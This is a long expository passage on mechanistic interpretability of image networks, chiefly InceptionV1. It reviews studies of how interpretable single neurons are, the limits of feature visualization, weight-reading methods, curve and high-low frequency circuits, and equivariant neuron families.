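Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine networks. The largest, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million weights, about 13 times as many as the smallest, InceptionV1. Some of the networks had learned from about a million ImageNet pictures, others from 400 million pictures from the web. The researchers reused the two-photograph task and collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 neurons from over 1,900 people, with about 30 people judging each neuron.

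Scale made no practical difference to participants' scores. With photographs as reference images, they scored around 80% on every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, scored slightly below InceptionV1. Photographs again helped participants more than synthesized images did. Synthesized images were more helpful for one network, a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input, but photographs still helped far more.

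The 80% score comes from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs lie at the very ends of a neuron's activation range. For two of the networks, the researchers also tested less extreme photographs, beginning with ones near the 99th percentile, where about 1% of pictures activate the neuron more strongly. This is still a high activation, though about 10,000 pictures in a collection of a million would exceed it. Scores dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs, and fell almost to chance when they were synthesized.

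The researchers checked whether the neurons behaved differently at the extremes than just below them, which would have made the task unfair. They found no separate peaks in the distribution of activations that would suggest such a difference. Participants seem to have learned what a neuron's strongest images look like without learning how the neuron behaves in general. Cammarata's labels for 3b:379 had a similar weakness at low activations, even though he had far more than nine images to learn from.

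### Scoring neurons without people

The researchers estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's neurons this way would have cost about $25,000. In 2024, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, replaced the participants with a calculation. It used DreamSim, a program tuned to match human judgements of how alike two pictures look.

Let E⁺ be the set of reference images that activate a neuron strongly and E⁻ the set that activate it weakly. For a new photograph *q*, let s(q, E) be its average similarity to the images in a set. The photograph's leaning towards the strong set is then

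Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

For a pair of new photographs, q⁺ with a high activation and q⁻ with a low one, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α sets how sharply the probability responds to differences in similarity. The neuron's score is the average of *p* over 20 such pairs.

The researchers used 5% of the neurons with human scores to set α. Across all the neurons that people had judged, the automatic scores correlated with the human ones at 0.80. The researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because each human score comes from a limited number of answers and is therefore noisy. In both InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, they then picked the 42 untested neurons with the highest automatic scores and the 42 with the lowest, and asked 236 new participants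 to judge them. As predicted, people found the first group easier than randomly chosen neurons and the second group harder.

This made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of between −0.5 and −0.6. The OpenAI team had spent its thousands of hours on what may be, by this measure, the most favourable network available. Its findings on the readability of single neurons are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a typical case.

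A high score means only that the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly look like one another and unlike those that activate it least. An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its neurons responded to colour. Its score peaked after the first pass through the training pictures, then declined while its accuracy kept rising. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that the network first learns simple detectors, for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognize. If so, part of the decline comes from the network learning more complex features, and a network with the best possible score would not necessarily be worth understanding.

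*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes four separate interpretability scores, which measure how clearly a neuron's example images share a theme, how many distinct meanings those images contain, how similar two concepts are, and how redundant a set of concepts is. Its user studies compared the first three with people's judgements. Separate scores are useful because a single number can't distinguish a neuron with two clear meanings from a neuron with one vague meaning.

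### What the strongest image can reveal

While all these experiments measure how much people learn in practice, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked in *Don't trust your eyes* what anyone could learn in principle. Researchers can use feature visualization to search for the images that activate a neuron most and least, but knowing where a function reaches its maximum and minimum usually reveals very little about its values elsewhere.

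For example, two neurons could take the same two pixels as input, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). One neuron computes 0.9 times the first pixel plus 0.1 times the second, and the other swaps these weights. Both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their visualizations are identical. Yet when the first pixel is white and the second is black, the first neuron outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1.

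Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose someone knows the images that produce a neuron's highest and lowest outputs, along with those outputs, f_max and f_min. If they guess that the output for any other image is halfway between the two, they will never be wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. For neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because for any method there is a possible neuron with the same visualizations on which the method does at least that badly. Guaranteeing a smaller error requires strong extra knowledge, for example that the output is a linear function of a single number.

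This is a worst-case result, and a guarantee is a demanding standard. A finite collection of photographs can't guarantee anything about an arbitrary function either, because the function could do anything on untested images. Participants in the human experiments predicted neurons' responses better than chance, so trained neurons are evidently more orderly than the worst case the proof allows for. Still, the proof rules out treating a visualization as sufficient evidence of what a neuron does.

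The circuits team can accept that, because it used visualizations much as programmers use variable names. A name such as "total_price" reminds the reader what a variable is meant to hold, but the code determines what it does hold. Similarly, a visualization needs only to be recognizable and roughly right, and other experiments have to establish the neuron's behaviour. This use is reasonable, but a poor visualization, like a badly chosen variable name, can still mislead whoever traces the circuit.

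Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether InceptionV1 processes synthesized images the way it processes photographs. They used neurons in the last layer, where labels show what each neuron should respond to. A good synthesized image for "cat" should activate many of the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats. At every layer, they measured how similar the activations were for a synthesized image and a photograph of the same class. They scaled this similarity so that 1 matched two photographs of the same class and 0 matched photographs of different classes.

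In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the synthesized images scored close to 0. These layers' responses to a synthesized cat were no more similar to their responses to photographs of cats than to their responses to photographs of pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some of this mismatch is harmless, since a synthesized image lacks a natural background and lighting, and early layers respond to both. Geirhos and colleagues accepted such low-level differences but argued that layers that detect object parts should still respond similarly to synthesized images and photographs. Their result is a serious problem for anyone who uses a last-layer visualization to explain how the network recognizes cats. It may matter less for a curve detector, which has only four layers before it.

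Someone with access to a network can also deliberately make its visualizations misleading, with little or no effect on how it classifies photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommended using feature visualization to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. They also recommended always combining it with other methods, as the OpenAI team had already advised.

### Texture and shape

An older doubt is whether image networks use shape much at all. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People mostly identified the pictures by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly relied on texture. If networks recognize objects by texture, a researcher who sees neurons for curves, heads and wheels may be projecting human ideas onto the network.

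The curve detectors are good evidence against the strong form of this doubt, that InceptionV1 detects only texture. They respond to bare drawn lines, which have no fur or skin, so the network does compute information about shape.

That doesn't refute the experiment with the elephant-skinned cat, which measured the network's final answers. A network can detect an outline in its fifth layer and still give more weight to texture later, when shape and texture conflict. The texture result is a reason to be cautious about neurons whose function the team inferred mainly from images. For example, 4b:409 might be responding to fur in the dog-head photographs. People who naturally notice shapes are likely to underestimate such explanations.

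### Whether selective neurons matter

The other doubt is whether neurons with a clear preference contribute much to the network's answers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each neuron favours one class of images:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. The value is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. The researchers then ablated neurons one at a time by fixing each neuron's output at zero, and recorded how much the network's errors increased.

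Morcos and colleagues removed neurons from three networks, trained on handwritten digits, on small pictures in ten classes, and on ImageNet. Removing highly selective neurons did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In the digit network, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.095. In the ten-class network the correlation was −0.43, so more selective neurons tended to matter less, mainly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on selective neurons, including searching for the image that activates a neuron most strongly, might be misleading.

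In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed the training to encourage or discourage class selectivity. Discouraging it raised one network's accuracy by more than 2%. In another network, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and accuracy fell by about 2% when they almost eliminated it. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried. This is stronger evidence than the ablations because it shows that networks can learn to classify well with hardly any class-selective neurons.

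Both studies are about preferences for classes, though, and most features the circuits team described are not classes. Curves occur in clocks, cups, wheels and snakes. If a curve detector has an average activation of 1.2 for clocks and 1.0 for everything else, its class selectivity is only 0.09, even if it responds to nothing but curves. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features and didn't know whether their results would extend to it. The doubt from these studies applies mainly to late layers, where a neuron may nearly represent a single class.

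Measuring damage across a whole test set can also hide what a neuron does. A neuron might be essential for ten of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, all of them dog breeds. Removing it could make the network fail on all ten while lowering its overall accuracy by about one percentage point. When the OpenAI team studied a neuron for right-facing animal heads, it avoided this problem by looking at animals that faced right.

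## Reading an algorithm from the weights

The tests described so far compare pictures with a neuron's responses but don't explain how the network produces those responses. To explain that, the OpenAI team examined the weights, which are the basis of its three remaining arguments about the curve detectors. The connections into these neurons look like a method for detecting curves. The neurons that receive their output detect shapes that contain curves, such as circles and spirals. Finally, a network with weights set by hand responds to curves in much the same way.

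*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) sets out the methods for this work. Researchers often publish pictures of a network's first-layer weights, which are easy to read because they apply directly to the image's red, green and blue channels. Deeper weights apply to the outputs of other neurons, which researchers have to understand first. Voss and colleagues knew of no earlier project that had read algorithms from deeper weights.

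### A grid of weights between two neurons

The weights between two convolutional layers form a table with four indices: the horizontal offset, the vertical offset, the earlier neuron and the later neuron. Choosing the two neurons leaves a small grid of weights, which is 5×5 for the curve detectors. Each cell holds the weight for one position relative to the later neuron. Positive weights excite the later neuron and negative weights inhibit it.

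The grid therefore shows where each earlier feature excites the later neuron. The car detector in mixed4c, for example, has positive weights from window detectors near the top of its grid and from wheel detectors near the bottom. Wheels and windows in the wrong places would excite it less.

Each curve detector has one such grid for each of the 256 neurons in mixed3a, or 6,400 weights in all. The team generally looked at the largest weights and left out the many small ones. Voss and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know how much of the explanation the small weights contain. It could be a lot, since five thousand weights of 0.01 add up to 50, while ten weights of 1 add up to 10.

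### Expanded weights and the missing ReLU

InceptionV1 doesn't store these 5×5 grids, because one of its narrow intermediate layers lies between mixed3a and the curve detectors. That layer compresses so much information into each channel that a channel often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a grid that starts from it hard to interpret.

The team's solution was to multiply together the weights on either side of the narrow layer and read the result as if the layer were not there. Let w_bi be the weight from neuron *i* of mixed3a to channel *b*, and let w_jb(u, v) be the weight from that channel to curve detector *j* at the offset (*u*, *v*). The expanded weight from *i* to *j* is

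W_ji(u, v) = Σ_b w_jb(u, v) · w_bi

The same method works across several full layers. The team replaced every non-linear step with its closest linear approximation and computed the gradient, which is how much a slight change in the earlier neuron's output changes the later neuron's output.

Expanding the weights can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in the individual steps. Neuron 208 of mixed3b responds to a black-and-white centre with colour around it. Its strongest inputs are five neurons that each detect black and white on one side and colour on the other, and their combined effect isn't obvious. The expanded weights from conv2d2, one layer further back, show that this effect is a preference for no colour in the centre.

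This convenience has a cost, because each intermediate channel has a ReLU. When the ReLU silences a channel, small changes in the channel's inputs have no effect on the later neuron. On a particular picture, the real influence of *i* on *j* through the narrow layer is

Σ_b w_jb(u, v) · m_b · w_bi

where m_b is 1 if channel *b* is active at that place and 0 if it is silent. Expanded weights set every m_b to 1. They therefore include connections that may be switched off in the picture at hand.

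The error can be large. Suppose an earlier neuron excites one channel with a weight of 1 and inhibits another with a weight of −1, and both channels excite the later neuron with a weight of 1. The expanded weight is 1 − 1 = 0, so the two neurons seem unconnected. But if the earlier neuron fires with an activation of 2 and nothing else is active, the first channel outputs 2, the second outputs 0, and the later neuron receives 2.

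This problem has no general fix. *Bilinear Decomposition*, a web article on an alternative kind of layer, explains that with a ReLU, no simple formula describes how features interact independently of the inputs. A bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums instead, so its weights alone determine the interactions, but this is only an option for new networks. For existing networks, Voss and colleagues suggested computing the gradient on a particular picture, finding the largest gradient that any picture could produce, or sorting the gradients from many pictures into a few typical cases. All three methods bring pictures back into the analysis, which loses part of the appeal of reading the weights.

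### Dividing up one response

Weights describe what could influence a neuron in any picture. To find out what did influence it in one picture, the team used attribution, which multiplies each activation by its weight:

A_i(u, v) = W_ji(u, v) · a_i(x + u, y + v)

Here a_i is the earlier neuron's activation at each place around the position (*x*, *y*). If the two layers connect directly, the attributions plus the constant b_j add up exactly to the input of the later neuron's ReLU.

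In an invented example, a neuron detects arches, which are curves shaped like a hill. It takes input from a small arch detector and a small bowl detector in the previous layer. Its weights are zero everywhere in its grid except at the top of the arch and its left and right sides. As in the real mixed3a, each small detector also responds weakly to the opposite curve. The first picture contains an arch in the right position. The second contains a bowl whose lowest point is where the top of the arch would be.

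| Input | Weight | Activation, arch | Attribution, arch | Activation, bowl | Attribution, bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small arch detector, top | +4 | 3 | +12 | 1 | +4 |
| Small arch detector, left | +3 | 2 | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| Small arch detector, right | +3 | 2 | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| Small bowl detector, top | −4 | 1 | −4 | 3 | −12 |
| Small bowl detector, left | −3 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Small bowl detector, right | −3 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
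| Total | | | +14 | | −8 |

If b_j is −3, the arch gives a sum of 11 and the neuron fires. The bowl gives −11, which the ReLU sets to zero. The bowl detector's negative weights stop the neuron from firing at the bowl, but they also weaken its response to the arch. Without them, the sums would be 21 for the arch and 1 for the bowl.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) applied the formula to neuron 3b:379. The attributions may not add up exactly because the narrow layer has a ReLU.

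The attribution images that revealed the "subtle curves" in disputed photographs show both features that excited the neuron and features that inhibited it. The team dropped the minus signs before synthesizing the images so that both would appear. A curve in such an image may therefore have lowered the neuron's response, so the image alone can't show that a curve made the neuron fire.

### The curve circuit

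The circuit that produces the curve detectors runs through the first five layers. It starts with Gabor filters, neurons that respond to an edge or stripe at one angle in a small patch of the picture. Later neurons combine these into crude line detectors, and then into better line detectors and small curve detectors. The ten curve detectors of mixed3b mainly combine the line detectors and small curve detectors of mixed3a.

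A short piece of a large curve is nearly straight, so a line detector or a small curve detector will respond to it if the detector's preferred angle roughly matches the curve's tangent at that point. The tangent is the straight line that touches the curve there and runs in the same direction. At each stage, a detector for a large curve therefore needs positive weights from smaller detectors at the places along its arc where their preferred angle roughly matches the tangent.

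Olah and colleagues found that, between mixed3a and mixed3b, when a small curve detector and a full curve detector prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the 5×5 grid form a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around it. If the two orientations differ slightly, the weights are often stronger at the end of the arc where the small detector fits better. If the orientations are opposite, the weights are negative along the whole arc.

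The negative weights probably explain why the "echoes" in mixed3a, the weak responses to curves turned by 180 degrees, are gone in mixed3b. Inhibition from opposing curves would remove them, as it removed the response to the bowl in the invented example. The weights and the separate behavioural tests agree, which is better evidence than either alone, but only an experiment on the weights could confirm the cause.

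Earlier layers contribute two more specialized kinds of curve detector. *Curve Detectors* describes neurons in conv2d2 that prefer several nested curves with the same orientation and increasing radii. The team believed these neurons help later ones respond to curves with a wide range of radii. Other neurons in conv2d2 respond to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it at right angles, and they help explain the "combing" in the feature visualizations.

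The weights also suggest how combing could be a by-product of convenient wiring, one of the explanations the team considered. A useful line detector must distinguish a single line from a texture of parallel stripes, and the network seems to achieve this partly by weakly inhibiting the detector when parallel lines appear alongside. A simple alternative is to excite the detector with perpendicular lines and let parallel lines silence the neurons that supply this excitation. A silenced neuron's output can't go below zero, so parallel lines can remove the extra excitation but can't inhibit the detector any further this way.

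### Weights that rotate

When the preferred orientation changes from one curve detector to the next, the grid of weights turns with it. If we write W_(α→β)(p) for the weight at place *p* from a small curve detector with orientation α to a full curve detector with orientation β, the pattern is approximately

W_(α+θ→β+θ)(R_θ p) = W_(α→β)(p)

where R_θ rotates the place *p* by the angle θ around the centre of the grid. Only the difference between the two orientations matters. If there were ten evenly spaced orientations in each layer, there would be 100 grids between them, but a researcher would have to understand only ten and could obtain the rest by rotation.

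For the family as a whole, the equation is an idealization of the real weights. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) illustrated the pattern with four curve detectors 90 degrees apart, which they acknowledged choosing for their clean weights and even spacing. A quarter turn is also the easiest case, because it maps a square grid exactly onto itself. At intermediate angles, the rotated positions fall between cells. The family's ten detectors are also unevenly spaced around the circle.

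InceptionV1's design does not require the rotational symmetry found in its weights. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) offers a mathematical reason why such symmetry might appear. It proves that if a network's output changes in a regular way when its input is transformed, then, under a technical assumption about the weights, some set of weights computes the same function with that regularity in every layer. But this may not explain the symmetry in InceptionV1's layers, because the network as a whole probably has little rotational symmetry. It was trained on mostly upright photographs, which gave no particular pressure to treat an upside-down dog like an upright one.

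### The hand-built copy

A pattern that looks like an algorithm might not work as one. *Curve Circuits* tested this by building curve detectors from scratch. Olah made the original version, and Cammarata extended it for the article. According to Olah's slides, it reimplemented hundreds of neurons across five layers, and a small Python program filled in all the weights. He called it a "clean room" reimplementation, a software engineering term for rebuilding a program from a description of what it does, without copying its code. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he described being able to write weights by hand as "a very high standard for understanding systems".

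The circuit has around 50,000 weights, too many for anyone to set plausibly by hand. A short program could produce them because the same few patterns recur, with one template for each kind of connection and a rotation for each orientation. This is good evidence that the team's description captures a regularity in the weights, since unrelated numbers would have needed a program about as long as the list of weights.

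The team compared how the copy and the original responded to drawn curves of many radii and orientations. The team reported that the artificial neurons "approximate" the natural ones across this range, and Olah and colleagues had earlier written that the handwritten weights "significantly mimic" the original detectors. Both descriptions are loose and concern drawn curves. The copy lacked the original's tolerance for different colours and textures, so it would presumably match less well on photographs.

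The result shows that combining edges, lines and small curves along an arc, with inhibition from opposing curves, is enough to produce neurons with roughly the right responses. If the team's account had left out an essential step, the copy should have failed even on simple drawings.

The claim that InceptionV1 uses this pattern to detect curves needs two pieces of evidence. The copy shows that the pattern can detect curves, and the trained weights show that InceptionV1 contains it. The copy's agreement with InceptionV1 isn't enough by itself, because two programs can produce the same answers by different methods. Some of the agreement may also come from the geometry of curves, since any competent curve detector should produce a triangle like that of 3b:379 on the heat map, whatever its weights.

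The copy also doesn't show what the thousands of small weights do. Olah left them out, and they would probably matter least on simple drawings. If they adjust the response to fur, shadows or cluttered backgrounds, a comparison on drawn curves wouldn't detect it. A stricter test would replace the trained neurons in InceptionV1 with the hand-built ones and measure how much its classifications change.

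### High-low frequency detectors

Most people would expect an image network to detect curves, and it is easy to imagine how to build them from edges. The method might therefore work only where researchers already know what they are looking for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) addressed this concern with a group of fifteen neurons in mixed3a that nobody on the team had expected.

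Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness alternates across a picture. Fine detail such as hair has a high frequency, and a blurred background has a low one. Each of the fifteen neurons responds to high frequency on one side of its receptive field and low frequency on the other. The photographs that activate them most strongly include ones of the lattice of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head and the rubber dots of a laptop's pointing stick, often against a blurred background. The neurons detect a change in texture whether or not an object ends there. One of them, for example, fires at the line between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen, and at the text of a watermark.

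To check this, the researchers drew patterns with a different frequency on each side of a dividing line, and varied the line's angle and the ratio between the frequencies. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together these ranges covered the full circle.

The network could have produced these neurons in at least two ways. It could have combined earlier neurons that already detected a change of texture at a particular angle, or it could have combined neurons that detect fine and coarse texture regardless of angle, placing them on opposite sides. We can tell which it did by examining the weights, but not by observing how the finished detectors behave.

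Most of the strong weights from conv2d2 to mixed3a:110 come from two groups of neurons. One group excites it on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the reverse. The same two groups appear in the weights of all the other high-low frequency detectors, in different spatial arrangements. One group responds to fine textures and the other to coarse or smooth ones. We would expect this if the network built the detectors in the second way.

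### Splitting the weights into two factors

The researchers checked the grouping with non-negative matrix factorization, a technique that approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few simpler patterns. They used a one-sided version, which splits the expanded weights like this:

W_ji(u, v) ≈ s_j,HF(u, v) · c_HF(i) + s_j,LF(u, v) · c_LF(i)

*HF* stands for high frequency and *LF* for low frequency, labels that the researchers added after seeing the result. The number c_HF(i) is how much neuron *i* of conv2d2 belongs to the high-frequency group. It can't be negative, and it is the same for every detector *j*. The grid s_j,HF(u, v) shows where that group excites or inhibits detector *j*, so its values can be positive or negative. The second term describes the low-frequency group in the same way.

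The equation is a much shorter description of a detector than its weights are. With a 3×3 grid, a detector has 1,728 expanded weights from the 192 neurons of conv2d2. The equation replaces them with two grids of nine numbers, plus two lists of 192 numbers that the whole family shares.

The five largest entries in the high-frequency list are 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55. In the low-frequency list, they are 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36 and 0.34. Each factor is therefore a direction in conv2d2 rather than a single neuron. The researchers synthesized an image for each direction, which gave a fine texture for one and a smooth pattern for the other. They then drew single-frequency textures and rotated them. The responses of both factors depended mainly on the frequency, in the predicted way, and depended little on the angle.

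At most positions in a detector's two grids, the high-frequency and low-frequency factors have opposite effects, with one exciting the detector and the other inhibiting it. If an image has the same texture everywhere, the excitation on one side roughly cancels the inhibition on the other. The detector gets a large sum only when high frequencies fall on the side where they excite it and low frequencies fall on the other side.

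This explanation is unusually simple, but the network's design makes the factorization easier. The connection from conv2d2 to these neurons goes through a narrow layer, which limits the number of patterns in the expanded weights even before factorization. Schubert and colleagues acknowledged that this might be one reason the two factors came out so clearly in InceptionV1. It is unlikely to be the whole reason, because they found similar factors in other networks without such a layer. But they didn't report how much of the weights the two factors leave unexplained.

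The researchers reported one exception, neuron 181 of conv2d2, which already detects contrasts in texture and so could have contributed to mixed3a:70 through its own spatial structure. If it did, its weights should have formed a solid positive stripe down the middle of the grid. Instead, they resembled those of an ordinary member of the high-frequency group. The researchers suggested that the neuron might simply respond more strongly to fine textures, which is plausible, but they proposed this after seeing the weights and didn't test it.

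Factorization isn't always this helpful. Voss and colleagues warned that a factor can mix unrelated things, just as a neuron can. Each factor also combines several neurons, but InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to each neuron separately, so a researcher who replaces the neurons with factors no longer knows exactly where negative values become zero. And if each group of neurons gets its own factors, the explanations are hard to combine into an account of the whole network.

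### From changes in texture to the edges of objects

In the next layer, mixed3b, the high-low frequency detectors mainly contribute to boundary detectors, which respond where one object ends and another begins. Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the square root of the sum of their squared weights from all the high-low frequency detectors. Squaring removes the sign of the weights, so a neuron can rank highly through inhibition as well as excitation. Eight of the top twenty neurons were boundary detectors of some kind. The rest included detectors for curved and line-like shapes, bumps and textures.

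Neuron 345 of mixed3b detects vertical boundaries. High-low frequency detectors excite it along a vertical line, mostly regardless of which side has the fine texture. This makes sense because a sharp object can be to the left or right of a blurred background. Edge detectors, colour-contrast detectors and line-ending detectors also excite the neuron, and all of them respond to signs that an object might end.

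Inhibition also helps neuron 314 detect double boundaries. Its weights from high-low frequency detectors are positive where a boundary should be and negative where the object should continue unbroken, so a change in texture in the wrong place lowers its activation.

Neuron 345 is also a real example of the problem with expanded weights. Neuron 89 of conv2d2 strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors, exciting some at the same places where it inhibits others. Both kinds excite neuron 345. Voss and colleagues found that these two influences cancelled when they multiplied the weights through, so frequency seemed to have almost no effect on neuron 345, which in fact depends on it. They could recognize the mistake because they had already studied the layer in between. Someone who started from the expanded weights could easily have concluded there was no connection.

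### Predicting the effect of an edit

All these readings have the same weakness. People are good at finding explanations that fit the weights, even when those explanations are wrong. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues had proposed testing such explanations by predicting what an edit to the weights would do, then making the edit and checking the result.

The curve circuit allows some precise predictions of this sort. Setting the weights from opposing curves to zero should bring the echoes back in mixed3b. Rotating all the grids into one curve detector by 90 degrees, and swapping its inputs for ones with orientations 90 degrees away, should shift its preferred angle by 90 degrees. If either prediction failed, that would show the reading was wrong or incomplete.

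The team reported few tests like this. The clearest is the experiment with right-facing animals on Olah's slides, but it removed a whole neuron, so anyone who knew from photographs what the neuron detects could have predicted the result without reading the weights. The result supports the team's description of the neuron more than their account of the circuit.

*Curve Detectors* lists techniques that came out of the project, including editing circuits to remove part of a neuron's behaviour. The most obvious application would be to remove the unwanted combing from curve detectors, but the researchers wrote only that they thought this was possible.

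Olah and colleagues did test a different kind of prediction. They trained a new network, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies, and expected it to learn the same rotated families they had found in InceptionV1. Its accuracy was "abysmal", but in mixed3b it learned recognizable curve and boundary detectors. The prediction could have failed, so the result supports their view of which features belong together. It is weaker evidence that they had correctly read the weights between those features.

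Outside researchers have described the evidence in similar terms. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) calls the team's work a promising template and says it gives "strong visual intuition" for how simple features combine into complex ones. For most of the circuits, "intuition" fairly describes what the pictures of weights provide. Olah and colleagues announced a later article that would test their theory of the dog-head circuit by editing the weights, but the thread ended in 2021 without it.

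## What the team found across the network, from edges to dog heads

The ten curve detectors and fifteen high-low frequency detectors are only 25 of the 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers. In 2020 the team published a catalogue of all 1,056, which grew out of Olah's project of spending at least a little time on each. The catalogue sorts the neurons into families whose members seem to detect variants of the same thing.

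### The early-vision catalogue

The team sorted neurons into families by looking at each neuron's feature visualization, the photographs that activate it, and its strongest weights from the previous layer and to the next. A few neurons have whole articles about them, but the team spent only a few minutes on many others.

The team called the families ad hoc. It suspected that some were "real", but it saw many others as categories of convenience or had little confidence in them, and it left open whether another way of sorting would be better. The catalogue is therefore a set of hypotheses. Strong evidence supports a few families, while many of the others are based on a quick human judgement.

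Automatic labeling also has problems. Network Dissection labels each neuron with the concept that best matches its activations. In mixed3b, it weakly matched many neurons with objects that a layer so close to the input is unlikely to detect. Its best match for neuron 372 was a cat, but the team thought the neuron detects whiskers pointing left. Whiskers usually appear with cats, so the match could be real even if the label is too broad.

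| Layer | Neurons | Main families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Edges at one angle (Gabor filters); one colour next to its opposite |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Edges regardless of exact position (complex Gabor filters); colour contrasts |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines, about a quarter of the layer; tiny curves and corners; textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | Curves, small circles, eyes and triangles; absence of colour; changes in texture |
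| mixed3b | 480 | Object boundaries; larger curves, circles and spirals; fur; crude heads |

The edge filters in InceptionV1's first layer are messier than those of most networks. The team guessed that the training signal did not reach the early layers well, because the network is older than the techniques that now prevent this. A version trained with one of those techniques has cleaner filters.

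Gabor filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. If one filter computes the sum *s* from a patch of the picture, the other computes −*s*, and the ReLU silences whichever is negative. A complex Gabor filter in conv2d1 has positive weights from both. With weights of 1 and no added constants, its output is

max(0, s) + max(0, −s) = |s|

An edge that is dark on the left might give *s* = 5, and the same edge with its sides swapped would give *s* = −5. Each simple filter responds to only one of the two edges, but the complex filter outputs 5 for both. When a striped pattern slides across the patch, *s* alternates between positive and negative, so combining the two simple filters also gives a response at positions where one alone would output 0.

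The black-and-white detector in mixed3a works by inhibition. Almost all its large weights are negative and come from neurons that detect colours. If those neurons have activations c₁ to cₙ, its output is roughly

max(0, b − w₁c₁ − … − wₙcₙ)

where the *w*s are positive. With so little excitation from other neurons, the detector presumably relies on the constant *b* to make it fire. It then fires at full strength when there is no colour and falls silent when any one colour is strong enough. The team summarized this as NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …). Such a neuron can help the network recognize greyscale photographs, which may be more common under some of ImageNet's labels than others.

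By mixed3b, the features are a mix of simple and sophisticated. Some neurons still detect a spot of one colour surrounded by another. Others detect a parting in fur, using simpler fur detectors from mixed3a arranged so that the strands converge. Many neurons in this layer fit no family. For example, some seem partway to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things.

A family's name can also suggest the wrong purpose. Mixed3a has triangle detectors, which combine lines at suitable angles. Later neurons seem to use them mostly as general detectors of several edges at once, though someone who knew only the name would probably expect them to help recognize triangular objects.

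### Copies of a feature, copies of a circuit

Families make the network easier to study because their members often have similar wiring. Of the motifs that the team identified, equivariance was the one it found most widely. In mathematics, a function *f* is equivariant if

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

for every transformation *g* in some set. For the curve detectors, let f(x) be the list of their ten activations at one position. Rotating the picture *x* by 36 degrees should then move every activation one place along the list. The uneven spacing of the real detectors makes this only approximately true.

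Olah and colleagues found many other kinds of copies. Colour detectors come in different hues, up to about the seventh or eighth layer. Circle detectors come in different sizes, usually in different layers. In the middle of the network, rotated copies largely give way to mirror images, such as detectors for snouts pointing left and right. There are even separate detectors for long-snouted and short-snouted versions of the same dog head, though these fit the mathematical definition only loosely.

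The weights turn along with the features, as they do between the small and large curve detectors. A simpler case is a small neuron that detects circles, which combines complex Gabor filters at many angles. At the top of a circle the outline is horizontal, so horizontal edges excite the neuron there. At the right-hand side the outline is vertical, so vertical edges excite it there. If W_θ(p) is the weight at place *p* from the filter with orientation θ, then

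W_(θ+φ)(R_φ p) = W_θ(p)

where R_φ is again a rotation around the centre of the grid. A quarter turn takes the top of the circle to its side and a horizontal edge to a vertical one, and the weight stays the same. Because a circle looks the same from every angle, only the inputs have to turn.

A second neuron uses the same filters to detect lines that spread out from a point. It differs from the first in the edge angle it responds to at each position. Vertical edges excite it at the top and horizontal edges at the side. The same pattern recurs at larger scales, where small curves form small circles and large curves form large ones.

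Olah and colleagues warned that a real family may lack a member or contain one with slightly different wiring. Anyone who understands one member and assumes the rest are the same could miss these exceptions. They also had to find the families by hand, which left open how common equivariance is.

### Measuring equivariance across networks

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, replaced the hand search with a calculation. They transformed a picture, for example by rotating it, and looked for a neuron whose response to the original picture, once rotated in the same way, matched neuron *c*'s response to the rotated picture:

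equivariance(c, g) = max_c′ S( f(gX)_c , g · f(X)_c′ )

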